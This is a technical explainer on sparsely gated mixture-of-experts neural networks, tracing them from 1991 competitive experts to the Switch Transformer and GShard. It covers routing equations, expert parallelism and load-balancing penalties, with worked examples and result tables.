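# Sparsely gated mixtures of experts: many subnetworks in one general-purpose model

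## Why build one network out of many parts?

A mixture of experts (MoE) is a neural network, or one layer of a neural network, that combines the outputs of several subnetworks, called experts. Another small network, the router (called the gating network in older papers), scores the experts for each input and determines how much each one contributes. In a sparsely gated mixture, only the few experts with the highest scores run for that input. The experts are usually small networks with the same architecture, and by definition they need not specialise in subjects that a person would recognise.

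Researchers have promoted the sparse version since 2017 as a way to build one model that learns very many tasks. But dividing a network into parts is a much older idea, and the people who first worked on it were not trying to save computation.

### Networks, tokens and parameters

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in a list of numbers that represents an image, a sound or a piece of text, and outputs another list, such as a probability for each word that might come next. Training sets the parameters. For each example, a program uses a formula called the loss to measure how far the network's output is from the desired one. It then works out, usually by backpropagation, whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. This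 method is called gradient descent. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch.

The simplest common design is the feed-forward network. It multiplies the input list by a matrix of parameters, applies a non-linear function to each result (commonly one that sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the hidden units. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication per input, so doubling the number of parameters roughly doubles the arithmetic for each input.

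Most current language models are transformers. A transformer reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of similar blocks. In each block, a step called attention updates each token's numbers using those of other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture of experts usually replaces this feed-forward network with a router and a set of experts (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts*).

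A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, while a sparse model uses only some of them. A sparse model therefore has two sizes, its total parameters and its active parameters, which are the ones it uses on a given token. If a layer has 64 experts of equal size and the router picks two for each token, the layer does the arithmetic of only two experts per token but must keep all 64 in memory.

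Multi-task learning means training one network on several tasks at once. Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, made the classic argument that when tasks share an internal representation, what the network learns for one can help it learn the others. Modularity means having parts with separate jobs. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, distinguish two kinds. A network has structural modularity if its connections are dense within each part and sparse between parts, and functional modularity if the parts do different things. An engineer can build the structure directly, but the parts have to develop their functions during training.

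One reason to divide a network is that separate parts might reduce interference, the harm that learning one task does to performance on another in the same network. The other reason is that if only some of the parts run on each input, a designer can add more parts, and therefore more parameters, without increasing the computation for each input.

### Experts that compete

The first reason was to reduce interference between subtasks. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues argued in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991) that a single network that learns different subtasks on different occasions suffers strong interference, so it learns slowly and does poorly on new examples. Because the subtasks share weights, a gradient step that helps with one changes weights that another depends on, and the next batch of examples may change them back. With several experts and a router, an error changes only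 the router and the one or two experts that handled the example, so the other experts keep what they have learned.

Hampshire and Waibel had already built a system of this kind in 1989, for problems where somebody knew beforehand how to split the work. Jacobs and colleagues wanted the split itself to come out of training, and they found that the obvious loss function worked against it. Write d for the desired output, oᵢ for the output of expert i, and pᵢ for the share that the router gives that expert, with the shares adding up to one. The obvious loss compares the target with the blend of all the outputs:

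E = ‖d − Σ pᵢoᵢ‖²

Suppose the target is 10 and two experts with equal shares produce 6 and 12. Their blend is 9, which is too low, so gradient descent pushes both outputs up, including the one that is already too high. Each expert learns to cancel the error the others leave, so a change in one expert changes the error that all the others have to correct. The experts therefore cooperate, and many of them end up contributing to every case.

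Jacobs and colleagues therefore imagined that the router picks a single expert at random, with probability pᵢ, and took the average error over those picks:

E = Σ pᵢ‖d − oᵢ‖²

Each expert now has to produce the whole answer by itself. In the example, the output of 6 moves up and the output of 12 moves down, whatever the other expert does. The router shifts its shares towards any expert whose error is below the weighted average. The squared errors here are 16 and 4, with an average of 10, so the second expert gains. The experts therefore compete, because the one that does slightly better on some kind of case gets a larger share of it, learns more from it, and pulls further ahead.

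A flaw remains in this version. Early in training, when the shares are still equal, the worst expert gets the biggest correction, simply because it has the furthest to go. For their experiments Jacobs and colleagues used a third loss:

E = −log Σ pᵢ exp(−½‖d − oᵢ‖²)

Statistically, this treats the desired output as a draw from a mixture of bell curves, one centred on each expert's answer, and training makes that draw as probable as possible. Training scales each expert's correction by how well that expert fits the case compared with the others. If two experts output 6 and 12 and the target is 10, the closer expert receives more than 99 per cent of the weight and the other hardly changes.

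The test was small, using recordings of 75 speakers (men, women and children) pronouncing four vowels. Each recording was reduced to two numbers, its first and second formants, which are resonant frequencies of the voice. Each expert could draw only a straight line between classes. Jacobs and colleagues compared mixtures of 4 and 8 such experts with ordinary networks of 6 and 12 hidden units, which had roughly as many parameters. They trained each system 25 times on 50 of the speakers and tested it on the other 25. The mixtures reached the agreed training error after 1,124 and 1,083 epochs on average, and the ordinary networks after 2,209 and 2,435. All four systems classified 88 per cent of the training cases and 90 per cent of the test cases correctly. The experiment is evidence that the mixture learns faster but not that it learns better, which it was poorly suited to test because every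 system stopped at the same training error.

The four vowels form two pairs, and the vowels within each pair are easy to confuse. In the run that Jacobs and colleagues traced, all eight experts first moved toward the same line, the best compromise that one expert could reach for all four vowels. Then small differences between them grew. One expert came to handle the first pair, and two others divided the second pair between them, their two straight lines together approximating a slightly curved boundary. The other five had shares of practically zero. In every simulation, only two or three experts remained in use.

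A companion study, *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1991), did find a gain in accuracy. It used ten vowels instead of four and tested on speakers absent from the training data. The mixture misclassified 15.1 per cent of cases and a single network 23.3 per cent. The mixtures often began with many more parameters, but the single networks made more errors on their training data than the mixtures made on new speakers, so overfitting alone cannot explain the gap. When the router also received the speaker's identity, it sorted the speakers roughly into men, women and children, without labels for those groups. In one typical run, one expert handled 84 per cent of the men and another handled 87 per cent of the children.

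Vowel recognition is a single task. The early experiment closest to multi-task learning is in Jacobs and Jordan's *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*. One of nine objects appeared at one of nine places on a simulated retina, and the system had to report either what the object was or where it was. It had three experts, two with hidden units and one without. With these images, only the "what" task needs hidden units. In every simulation, the "what" task went to an expert with hidden units and the "where" task went to the one without. Routing was easy, though, because the router's input was a label identifying the task, which a language model doesn't get with each token.

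In *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, Jordan and Jacobs (1993) arranged the experts as the leaves of a tree with a router at every fork. Each router divides the space of inputs further, with soft boundaries, so that an input near a border counts partly on both sides. They trained the tree with expectation-maximisation instead of gradient descent. This statistical procedure alternates between estimating which expert most probably produced each example and refitting every expert to its estimated share. On a simulated robot arm with four joints, a tree of 16 experts converged in 35 epochs, while a comparable ordinary network needed 5,500 and failed to reach a reasonable error in five runs out of ten. The ordinary network's successful runs were slightly more accurate than the tree, with a relative error of 0.09 against 0.10. Much of the difference in speed may come from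 the new training procedure rather than the division into experts, since the comparison changed both at once.

Jordan and Jacobs also noted that dividing a problem leaves each part with fewer examples to learn from, which makes its estimates noisier. They used soft boundaries partly so that neighbouring regions could share data. The same drawback follows from Caruana's argument, because keeping tasks in separate experts prevents them from helping one another as well as from interfering.

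### Conditional computation

None of these systems saved any computation. The losses and final answers used every expert's output, so every expert ran on every input, even when its share was effectively zero. The extra computation hardly mattered because the networks were so small.

Bengio (2013), in *Deep Learning of Representations*, argued that anything close to human competence would take many times more parameters than the networks of the day had, partly because of the amount of knowledge involved and partly because larger models kept performing better. In most learning systems, the computation needed for a prediction grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Decision trees are an exception because each test rules out a whole branch, so a balanced tree with a million leaves needs only about twenty tests per prediction. Bengio proposed giving neural networks the same property and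 called it conditional computation. *Conditional Computation in Neural Networks for faster models* (2015) gives the example of an input that looks like a car, for which the network need only compute the units that detect vehicles. *Exponentially Increasing the Capacity-to-Computation Ratio for Conditional Computation in Deep Learning* (2014) describes the goal as increasing a model's capacity relative to the computation it uses.

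In Bengio's scheme, some units act as gates that multiply the outputs of other units. When a gate is exactly zero, the program can skip computing the unit it multiplies. A decision tree follows only one branch at each split, but several gates can be nonzero at once, so the same units can be used in many combinations.

The hard part is training the gates. If the experts sit at the very end of a network, one can check what error each would have made and train the gate to prefer the best. This check isn't available for a gate in the middle of a network, and the number of possible gate settings grows exponentially with the number of gates. Bengio suggested adding some randomness to the choice, so that settings which would otherwise never be used are sometimes tried and their results can guide the training.

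Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their network had a layer of 2,000 hidden units with a gate on each, and a penalty during training kept about 10 per cent of the gates open. The best of four training methods computed gradients as if each on-off gate simply passed its input through, and reached a test error of 1.39 per cent. A network with only 200 hidden units, which they chose to match the amount of computation, reached 1.92 per cent. Extra parameters can therefore improve accuracy even when most of them stay off. But gating reduced computation by only about a fifth, and the gating network accounted for most of what remained. Based on the layer sizes in the paper, the gating network took about 1.1 million multiplications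 per image and the open tenth of the hidden layer another 0.16 million, against nearly 1.6 million for the whole hidden layer without gates.

### From whole model to layer

In the systems of the 1990s, the mixture was the entire model. Inputs went to the experts, and their blended answers were the output. Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever (2013), in *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts*, stacked two mixtures in a single network, each with its own router. The second router receives the output of the first mixture, so an input takes a path through both layers. The number of possible paths multiplies with every layer, so two layers of four experts each give sixteen paths from eight experts.

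Eigen and colleagues trained a network with two layers of experts on handwritten digits shifted at random by up to four pixels. The first layer came to choose experts by the digit's position alone, and the second by its identity alone. This division, which the training did not specify, resembles the one in the "what" and "where" experiment of two decades earlier, but here the router received no label indicating the task. The division did not improve accuracy. In the largest version, the stacked mixture had a test error of 1.42 per cent, compared with 1.33 per cent for the same network with just one expert in its second layer and 1.30 per cent for an ordinary network with as many parameters.

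The 1991 problem of idle experts also recurred. The experts that did best on the first few examples received larger shares, so they trained more and their shares grew further, until they crowded out the rest. Eigen and colleagues kept a running total of what each expert had received, set an expert's share to zero whenever its total ran too far ahead of the average, and removed this rule for the last phase of training. They acknowledged that their model did not yet save computation, because it still blended the outputs of all the experts. To do so, it would have to keep only the top few.

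*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) introduced sparse mixtures at large scale and explained why conditional computation had mostly not been achieved in practice before then. Graphics processors are much faster at arithmetic than at branching. They also work efficiently only on large batches of examples, and splitting a batch among many experts leaves each with a small one. Finally, earlier experiments had used sets of at most 600,000 images, and Shazeer and colleagues doubted that the labels of so few images were enough to train a network with millions of parameters, let alone billions.

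By then the argument for dividing a network had largely changed. Jacobs and colleagues needed the router to send conflicting subtasks to different experts, so it mattered which expert got which case. Bengio's purpose was to save computation by leaving most of the network switched off, and the saving is the same however the router splits the inputs. Switching experts off might also reduce interference, because an expert that does not run on an input is not corrected by it. Bengio and colleagues themselves mentioned fewer interactions between parameters as a possible benefit of sparse updates. But this protects a task only if the tasks that would disturb it go to other experts, and dividing a network into parts does not guarantee that the parts will specialise. When Béna and Goodman trained pairs of small modules, each with its own digit to recognise, the modules specialised only weakly unless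 there were almost no links between them. Theirs was a toy network without a router, so the result does not establish how mixtures of experts behave. It remains an open question whether a router that reduces a large network's computation will also keep its tasks from interfering with one another.

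## How does a sparsely gated layer work?

The layer that Shazeer and colleagues introduced in 2017 fits between two ordinary layers of a larger network. It takes in the list of numbers that represents one word or token at that point in the network and passes on a new list. It contains a router and anywhere from a handful to many thousands of experts, each with its own parameters.

### From scores to gate values

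Write x for the input, Eᵢ(x) for the output of expert i, and G(x)ᵢ for its gate value, the weight that the router gives to that output. The layer's output is the weighted sum

y = Σ G(x)ᵢ Eᵢ(x)

Older mixtures used the same formula to combine their experts' outputs, but in the 2017 version most gate values are exactly zero, so most experts don't need to run.

The router computes the gate values in four steps. It first multiplies the input x by a matrix W_g, which has one column for each expert, to give each expert a score, (x · W_g)ᵢ. The score is a weighted sum of the input's numbers, and it is high when the input resembles the weights in that expert's column. This scoring is linear and uses no hidden units, so the router is small. For an input of 512 numbers, each extra expert adds 512 weights to W_g, while the expert itself may have a million parameters.

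The router then adds random noise to each score:

H(x)ᵢ = (x · W_g)ᵢ + εᵢ · softplus((x · W_noise)ᵢ)

Here εᵢ is a fresh random number from the standard bell curve, and softplus(z) = log(1 + eᶻ) turns any number into a positive one. W_noise is a second trainable matrix, which controls how much noise each expert's score gets for each kind of input. The noise sometimes lifts a lower-scoring expert into the selection, which helps spread the tokens over the experts. Shazeer and colleagues set both matrices to zero at the start of training, so the first selections are random.

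In the third step, KeepTopK, the router keeps the k highest scores and replaces all the others with minus infinity. Finally it applies the softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to one:

G(x) = softmax(KeepTopK(H(x), k)), where softmax(v)ᵢ = exp(vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)

Since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, every rejected expert gets a gate value of exactly zero.

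Take four experts with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0, let k be 2, and leave out the noise. The router keeps 2.0 and 1.0. Their exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 10.11, so the gate values are about 0.73 and 0.27. The third and fourth experts never run. If the first expert outputs 3 and the second outputs 5, the layer's output is 0.73 × 3 + 0.27 × 5, or about 3.54. (Real experts output lists of hundreds of numbers, and the same two weights apply to every number in the list.)

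With thousands of experts, scoring them all takes a lot of computation. In the 2017 language models, a single router over 4,096 experts would have needed about 4.2 million multiplications per word for its two matrices, as many as the four selected experts needed. For layers of this size, Shazeer and colleagues divided the experts into 16 groups of 256 and used two levels of routers. The first router picks two groups, and a second router in each of those groups picks two experts. An expert's final weight is its own gate value multiplied by its group's. Four experts still run, but the routers compute 528 scores instead of 4,096.

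### Which parts receive a gradient

The experts and the router learn together by ordinary backpropagation, but the prediction error for one token affects only some of their parameters. Suppose an output somewhat above 3.54 would have improved the prediction in the example. Backpropagation then pushes the outputs of both active experts up in proportion to their gate values, so the first expert's output gets about 2.7 times as large a push as the second's. The second expert's output is pushed up even if the ideal output was 4 and its output of 5 was already too high. Jacobs and colleagues designed their competitive losses in 1991 to avoid this effect, but those losses compare each expert's output with a known target, and a layer in the middle of a network has no target of its own.

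The experts still compete to some extent through the router. A small increase in the first expert's score shifts weight from the second expert's output of 5 to the first's output of 3, which lowers the layer's output by about 0.39 per unit of increase. Since the output should rise, training lowers the first expert's score and raises the second's. The gradient also passes through the router into x, so earlier layers adjust their representations partly according to how those representations are routed.

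The third and fourth experts and their columns in W_g receive no gradient from this token, because a small change in their scores would not change the output. Only the separate losses that keep the load even can move those scores. But if the third expert's score rose past 1.0, that expert would replace the second one, with a weight of 0.27, and the output would jump. Shazeer and colleagues called such jumps "theoretically scary discontinuities" but had not seen them cause problems in practice.

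The jumps in the layer's output, which occur where the choice of experts changes, limit what the router can learn. *ProbMoE* (Zhao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) splits the derivative of the output with respect to a router score into two terms. One describes how the score changes the weights of the experts already chosen, and the other how it changes which experts are chosen. The second term is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined, and conventional training drops it. Training therefore directly adjusts how the router weights the experts it has picked, but only indirectly adjusts which ones it picks.

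### Routing to a single expert

Running one expert per token would take less computation than running two, but with k = 1 the 2017 router cannot learn from the prediction error. When only one score is left, the softmax divides its exponential by itself. The gate value is therefore 1 whether the score is 2.0 or 20, and its derivative with respect to the score is zero. Shazeer and colleagues noted that the gate values have nonzero derivatives if k is greater than 1. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) later reported that the 2017 team also suspected that a router could not learn without comparing at least two experts.

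The Switch Transformer, the language model that Fedus and colleagues built, nevertheless uses k = 1. Its router applies the softmax to the scores of all the experts first, then selects the highest, and leaves that value as it is. In the example, the first expert's gate value is now 0.64 instead of 1:

| Expert | Score | Gate value, 2017 router, k = 2 | Gate value, 2017 router, k = 1 | Softmax over all four | Gate value, Switch, k = 1 |
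|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |

The value of 0.64 depends on the score, so it has a derivative. Training raises the first expert's score if a stronger contribution from that expert would have reduced the error, and lowers it if a weaker one would have. After enough reductions, another expert has the highest score. The scores of the idle experts now receive a gradient too, since they appear in the denominator of the softmax, but this gradient reflects only whether the active expert should have contributed more or less. As Fedus and colleagues acknowledged, the router gets no information about how well another expert would have done.

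In *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts*, Riquelme, Puigcerver and colleagues (2021) made the same change in an image model, again because the earlier order makes the router's gradients zero almost everywhere when k = 1. They also found that the new order performed better for larger k.

Applying the softmax before selecting the top k makes a difference only if the router does not rescale the selected values afterwards. Many current models apply the softmax to all the scores, select the top k, and divide the selected values by their sum. *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025) gives this formula for top-k routing, which it calls the most prevalent mechanism. In the example, the division turns 0.64 and 0.23 back into 0.73 and 0.27, so apart from the noise, this router is equivalent to the 2017 one. With k = 1, it would again produce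 a constant 1. With this rescaling, the router differs from the 2017 one only where designers replace the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others.

Without the rescaling, the chosen expert's output shrinks to 64 per cent of its size. This hardly matters when the expert and the router train together from the beginning, since the expert can learn to produce larger outputs. It matters more when the experts were trained beforehand with their outputs at full size. *Learning to Select, Not Relearn* (2026) describes a system that adds small, separately trained modules to an existing language model and runs one of them at a time. The system gives the chosen module a weight of exactly 1 when computing the output, but uses the gradient of the softmax when correcting the router. Bengio, Léonard and Courville used a similar substitution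 for their on-off gates in 2013.

Fedus and colleagues compared routing each token to one expert with routing it to two, using 128 experts in each layer. When each expert had room for exactly its average share of the tokens, the model using one expert per token reached a set level of quality in 62.8 hours, and the model using two took 80.1 hours. With twice as much room, the model using two was slightly faster, at 68.7 hours against 72.8. The router can therefore learn with only one expert per token, though whether a second expert shortened training in this comparison depended on how much room each expert had.

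### Spreading the experts over many processors

Skipping most of the experts saves arithmetic but not necessarily time. A processor must load an expert's parameters from memory before using it, and loading takes equally long whether one token needs them or a thousand. Processors therefore handle tokens in large batches. But if the router picks k of n experts for each of b tokens, each expert receives only kb/n tokens on average. Shazeer and colleagues named this the shrinking batch problem, and it gets worse as the number of experts grows.

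Their remedy starts from the usual way of training on several processors. Each processor holds a full copy of the network, works on its own share of the text, and combines its gradients with those of the others. Shazeer and colleagues kept this arrangement for the ordinary layers and the router. Of each expert, however, they kept only one copy in the whole cluster, and they divided the experts among the processors. A sparse layer then works as follows:

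1. Each processor runs its copy of the router on its own tokens.
2. It sends each token's list of numbers to the processors that hold the chosen experts.
3. Each expert processes all the tokens that have arrived for it, from every part of the cluster, as one batch.
4. The results travel back, and the original processor adds them up according to the gate values.

With d processors, each working on b tokens, an expert now receives about kbd/n tokens, which is d times as many as before. For example, the model with 4,096 experts trained on 16 graphics processors, with a total batch of about 300,000 words and four experts per word. If each processor had run the experts only on its own words, each expert would have received about 18 words at a time. Pooling the words from all 16 processors raised this to nearly 300. With this method, now known as expert parallelism, twice as many processors can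 hold twice as many experts. If the total batch also doubles, each processor's memory needs and each expert's batch stay the same.

Shazeer and colleagues made the batch larger still by letting the preceding layer finish a whole stretch of text and then applying the sparse layer to all positions in that text together.

A sparsely gated layer adds traffic between processors, because the experts stay where they are and tokens have to be sent to them and back. An expert with m inputs, h hidden units and m outputs does 2mh multiplications on a token and exchanges 2m numbers with the rest of the network, so it does h multiplications for every number sent. A processor of that time could perform thousands of operations in the time it took to send one number, so experts with few hidden units would have left it idle. In the measurements of Shazeer and colleagues, the sparse language models that used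 less computation mostly performed between 0.74 and 0.90 trillion operations per second on each processor, while comparable dense models performed between 1.07 and 1.29 trillion. A sparse model can therefore take longer than a dense one that does the same amount of arithmetic. The sparse model that used the most computation, which had experts with 8,192 hidden units instead of 1,024, reached 1.56 trillion.

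### The results of 2017

Shazeer and colleagues tested the layer on language modelling, the task of predicting the next word. They measured perplexity. A perplexity of 40 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely words. The models were LSTM (long short-term memory) networks, not transformers. An LSTM is a recurrent network that processes a text word by word and carries a summary of it forward. The sparse layer sat between two LSTM layers.

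The first test used the one-billion-word benchmark, a public collection of about 829 million words from news articles. All the models in the main comparison did between 8 and 9 million multiplications per word, not counting the final layer that picks the word. Four experts of about a million parameters each ran at every position. With only four experts in total, all of them ran every time, and the perplexity was 45.0, about the same as for dense models with equal computation. It fell to 39.7 with 32 experts, to about 36 with 256 and to 34.1 with 4,096, which is 24 per cent lower than with four. Going from 4 to 256 experts lowered perplexity by about 9 points, while going from 256 to 4,096 lowered it by only about 2.

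The best published model at the time had a perplexity of 34.7 after the same number of passes through the data, and it used about 17 times as much computation per word as the model with 4,096 experts. When Shazeer and colleagues kept about 4 billion parameters in the sparse layer but raised the computation to 34 million multiplications per word, perplexity fell further, to 31.3, and at 143 million multiplications it fell to 28.0.

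They suspected that the gains had flattened because the text was too short to fill so many parameters, and repeated the test on about 100 billion words from Google's internal news collection. Computation per word again stayed roughly constant:

| Experts | Parameters (without the word-specific layers) | Perplexity after 10 billion words | Perplexity after 100 billion words |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (dense LSTM) | 8 million | 54.5 | 47.0 |
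| 32 | 38 million | 48.5 | 40.4 |
| 256 | 273 million | 42.8 | 35.3 |
| 1,024 | 1.1 billion | 40.3 | 32.7 |
| 4,096 | 4.3 billion | 38.9 | 30.9 |
| 16,384 | 17.2 billion | 38.2 | 29.7 |
| 65,536 | 68.8 billion | 38.2 | 28.9 |
| 131,072 | 137.6 billion | 39.8 | 29.2 |

With 65,536 experts, perplexity after the full 100 billion words was 39 per cent lower than for the dense model. With 131,072 experts, it was slightly higher than with 65,536, and Shazeer and colleagues suggested too much sparsity as a possible reason. The results are consistent with a shortage of training data for each expert. Jordan and Jacobs had warned in 1993 that dividing a problem leaves each part with fewer examples. At four experts per word, each of the 131,072 experts saw only about 3 million words during training, roughly three for each of its parameters. More text narrowed the gap between the two largest models from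 1.6 points after 10 billion words to 0.3 after 100 billion, as expected if a shortage was the cause. However, the final difference is small and comes from a single pair of models.

The largest model was also slow, at 0.30 trillion operations per second on each processor, compared with 0.72 trillion for the model with half as many experts. To keep the models comparable, Shazeer and colleagues had not enlarged the batch along with the cluster, so the shrinking batch problem recurred, and each expert received an average of about 76 words at a time.

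The third test was translation between a single pair of languages, with GNMT, Google's translation system at the time, as the dense comparison. Shazeer and colleagues removed more than two-thirds of GNMT's LSTM layers and inserted two sparse layers with up to 2,048 experts each. This raised the parameter count from 278 million to 8.7 billion but cut the multiplications per step from 214 million to 85 million. BLEU, the usual score for translations, measures how closely the output matches human translations, on a scale up to 100. The sparse model scored 40.56 from English to French, 1.34 points more than GNMT, and 26.03 from English to German, 1.12 more. A version of GNMT with an additional round of reinforcement learning scored 39.92 in French, only 0.64 less than the sparse model. On Google's own English–French data, the sparse model led by 1.01 points after a sixth of the training time.

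These translation models chose experts slightly differently from the method described above. They ran faster if all experts received the same number of tokens, so during training each expert took the tokens with the highest gate values for it, up to a fixed number. Each token therefore got four experts on average rather than exactly four. The translation scores are evidence for sparse layers in general, but not for the noisy top-k router, which was used for the language-modelling results.

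### Into the transformer

Transformers soon replaced recurrent networks, and the layer fits naturally in place of a transformer's feed-forward network. That network processes each token separately, so different tokens can go through different feed-forward networks without any other change to the block. Fedus and colleagues credit *Mesh-TensorFlow* (2018), a software library for splitting networks over many processors, with first putting experts there, though without published results on language tasks.

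In *GShard*, Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020) built a large transformer that translates from 100 languages into English. They replaced every other feed-forward network with a sparse layer, in both the half that reads the source sentence and the half that writes the translation. Each expert had the shape of an ordinary feed-forward network. The largest version they reported on had 36 blocks with 2,048 experts in every sparse layer, nearly 37,000 experts in all, and 600 billion parameters. It trained in four days on 2,048 of Google's TPU processor cores, with one expert from each sparse layer on each core. Increasing the model's size 16-fold, from 37 billion to 600 billion parameters, increased the computation needed for training 3.6-fold.

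Their router sends each token to at most two experts and rescales the two gate values to add up to one. It always tries the first expert, but uses the second only with a probability of twice its gate value, since an expert with little weight adds little to the output. In the example with gate values of 0.73 and 0.27, the second expert would run about 54 per cent of the time. The hardware also requires fixed batch sizes, so each expert has a limited number of places. If a token's experts are full, the token skips the layer and passes to the next one unchanged.

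Lepikhin and colleagues also automated how work is divided between processors. A programmer writes the model as if for one very large machine and marks a few arrays as split or copied. The compiler handles the rest, including the exchange of tokens before and after the experts.

Fedus and colleagues simplified the design further by using one expert per token, and applied it to general language modelling. Their largest model had 1.6 trillion parameters, with 2,048 experts in each of its 15 layers. They found that the router needs more numerical precision than the rest of the network. Large models usually calculate with coarsely rounded 16-bit numbers to save time and memory. A model with 32 experts failed to train when it used 16-bit numbers throughout. When they used 32-bit numbers only inside the router, the model trained about as well as one that used them everywhere, and it was as fast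 as the 16-bit version.

Experts can also be placed outside the feed-forward network. Fedus and colleagues tried them inside the attention step, in place of the matrices that prepare each token for comparison with the others. This improved predictions slightly, but training with 16-bit numbers failed again, and they left it out of the final design.

### Tokens, not tasks

In all these models, every sparse layer has its own router, which selects experts for each token separately. In an illustration by Fedus and colleagues, the adjacent tokens "More" and "Parameters" go to different experts. In the next sparse layer, another router with its own weights selects again for both tokens, from a different set of experts. A single sentence can therefore pass through dozens of experts. For images, the model of Riquelme and colleagues cuts each picture into a grid of patches and routes each patch separately,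 so different parts of one photograph can go to different experts.

The router's only input is x, the token's current list of numbers. Unlike the input in Jacobs and Jordan's "what" and "where" experiment, x contains no label identifying the task. Lepikhin and colleagues' router learned its choices from the data, without prior knowledge of the tasks or of which languages are related, and they presented this as a strength.

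Information about the task can still reach the router indirectly. After the first attention step, the numbers representing a token reflect the words around it, so the same word may go to one expert in a French sentence and another in an English one, or to different experts depending on an earlier instruction. But the router will use this information only if that helps reduce the training loss. The equations don't require it to send two tokens from translation tasks to the same expert, or to send tokens from a poem and a computer program to different experts.

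A designer can assign separate parameters to each task directly. Fedus and colleagues mention a 2021 translation system by Fan and others that uses a fixed rule to give each group of languages its own set of parameters. With a learned router, two tasks share an expert whenever their tokens produce similar scores, and they can then interfere with each other.

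## How is the work shared out among the experts?

The routing equations don't require a router to use all its experts. If it sends most tokens to a few of them, the others take up memory without contributing much, and the rest of the cluster has to wait for the processors that hold the busy experts. Designers of sparse models therefore add a mechanism to spread the tokens across the experts, and they have changed that mechanism several times since 2017.

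### How a router collapses

Shazeer and colleagues observed that a router without a mechanism to spread the work tends to end up giving large weights to the same few experts for every input. This state, called router collapse, results from a feedback loop that Eigen and colleagues had already observed in 2013. The experts that do best early on get more of the inputs, so they train more and improve further relative to the rest. A sparse layer makes the loop stronger, because the experts that do not run learn nothing from the prediction error. After a while, sending a token to one of them would make the prediction worse, so training to reduce that error does not push the router to use them.

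The 1991 mixtures also left most of their experts idle, but their task, distinguishing four vowels, needed only two or three. Idle experts are a problem in a network that uses many experts to hold more parameters, because the parameters in the idle ones go unused.

Some recent papers use the word "collapse" differently. In *Eigenvectors of Experts are Training-free Non-collapsing Routers*, Do, Le and Tran (2026) use it to mean that the experts, and the router's weights for them, have grown too much alike, which can happen even when every expert receives the same number of tokens. They reported this kind of router collapse in all ten of the current models they examined.

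### Penalties for uneven loads

In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues added two terms to the training loss to spread the work more evenly. The first uses each expert's importance, which they defined as the sum of its gate values over a batch. The penalty is the squared coefficient of variation of these sums (the coefficient is their standard deviation divided by their mean), multiplied by a weight that the designer sets. For four experts, the squared coefficient is 1.08 if they have 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent of the total importance, and zero if they have 25 per cent each.

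Equal importance does not guarantee equal work, because one expert may get a few tokens with large gate values and another many tokens with small ones. The second term therefore concerns load, the number of tokens an expert receives. A count has no useful gradient, since a small change in a score usually leaves it unchanged, so Shazeer and colleagues replaced it with a probability based on the router's random noise. For each token and expert, they computed how likely the expert would be to make the top k if the router redrew that expert's noise and kept the other experts' noise the same.

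The four scores in the earlier example were 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0. Suppose that k = 2, the noise level is 1 for every expert, and the first draws were all zero. The third expert needs a score above 1.0 to be chosen, so it needs a new draw above 0.9, which happens 18 per cent of the time. The four experts' probabilities of being chosen are 0.97, 0.82, 0.18 and 0.02. Summing each expert's probabilities over the batch gives a smooth estimate of its load, and the penalty is again the squared coefficient of variation of the loads. The two experts that did not run receive a gradient on their scores through these probabilities.

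To see how much the penalties mattered, Shazeer and colleagues trained the same language model, with 256 experts and four running on each word, under six settings:

| Weight on importance | Weight on load | Perplexity | Load of the busiest expert, relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 39.8 | 17.80 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 35.6 | 1.47 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 35.7 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 35.6 | 1.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 35.7 | 1.37 |
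| 1.0 | 1.0 | 35.7 | 1.07 |

Without either penalty, the busiest expert processed about 28 per cent of all words, whereas an even split would have given it 1.6 per cent. The model's perplexity was 39.8, almost exactly that of a balanced model with only 32 experts on the same benchmark (39.7), so the imbalance cancelled the benefit of having 256 experts. Either penalty alone restored the quality. Raising both penalty weights a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1.0, made the loads more even and left perplexity unchanged. That result may not hold for other models, since this one had a single sparse layer and was trained only on news.

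Fedus and colleagues merged the two penalties into one, close to the loss that Lepikhin and colleagues had used in GShard. For N experts it is

loss = α · N · Σ fᵢPᵢ

where fᵢ is the fraction of the batch's tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability that the router's softmax gives that expert, and α is the weight. Suppose that for four experts both f and P are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The sum of the products is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52, and multiplying by four gives 2.08. With equal shares of 0.25, the result is 1. When f and P agree, as here, the formula always equals one plus the squared coefficient of variation, so it is the 2017 penalty in a simpler form.

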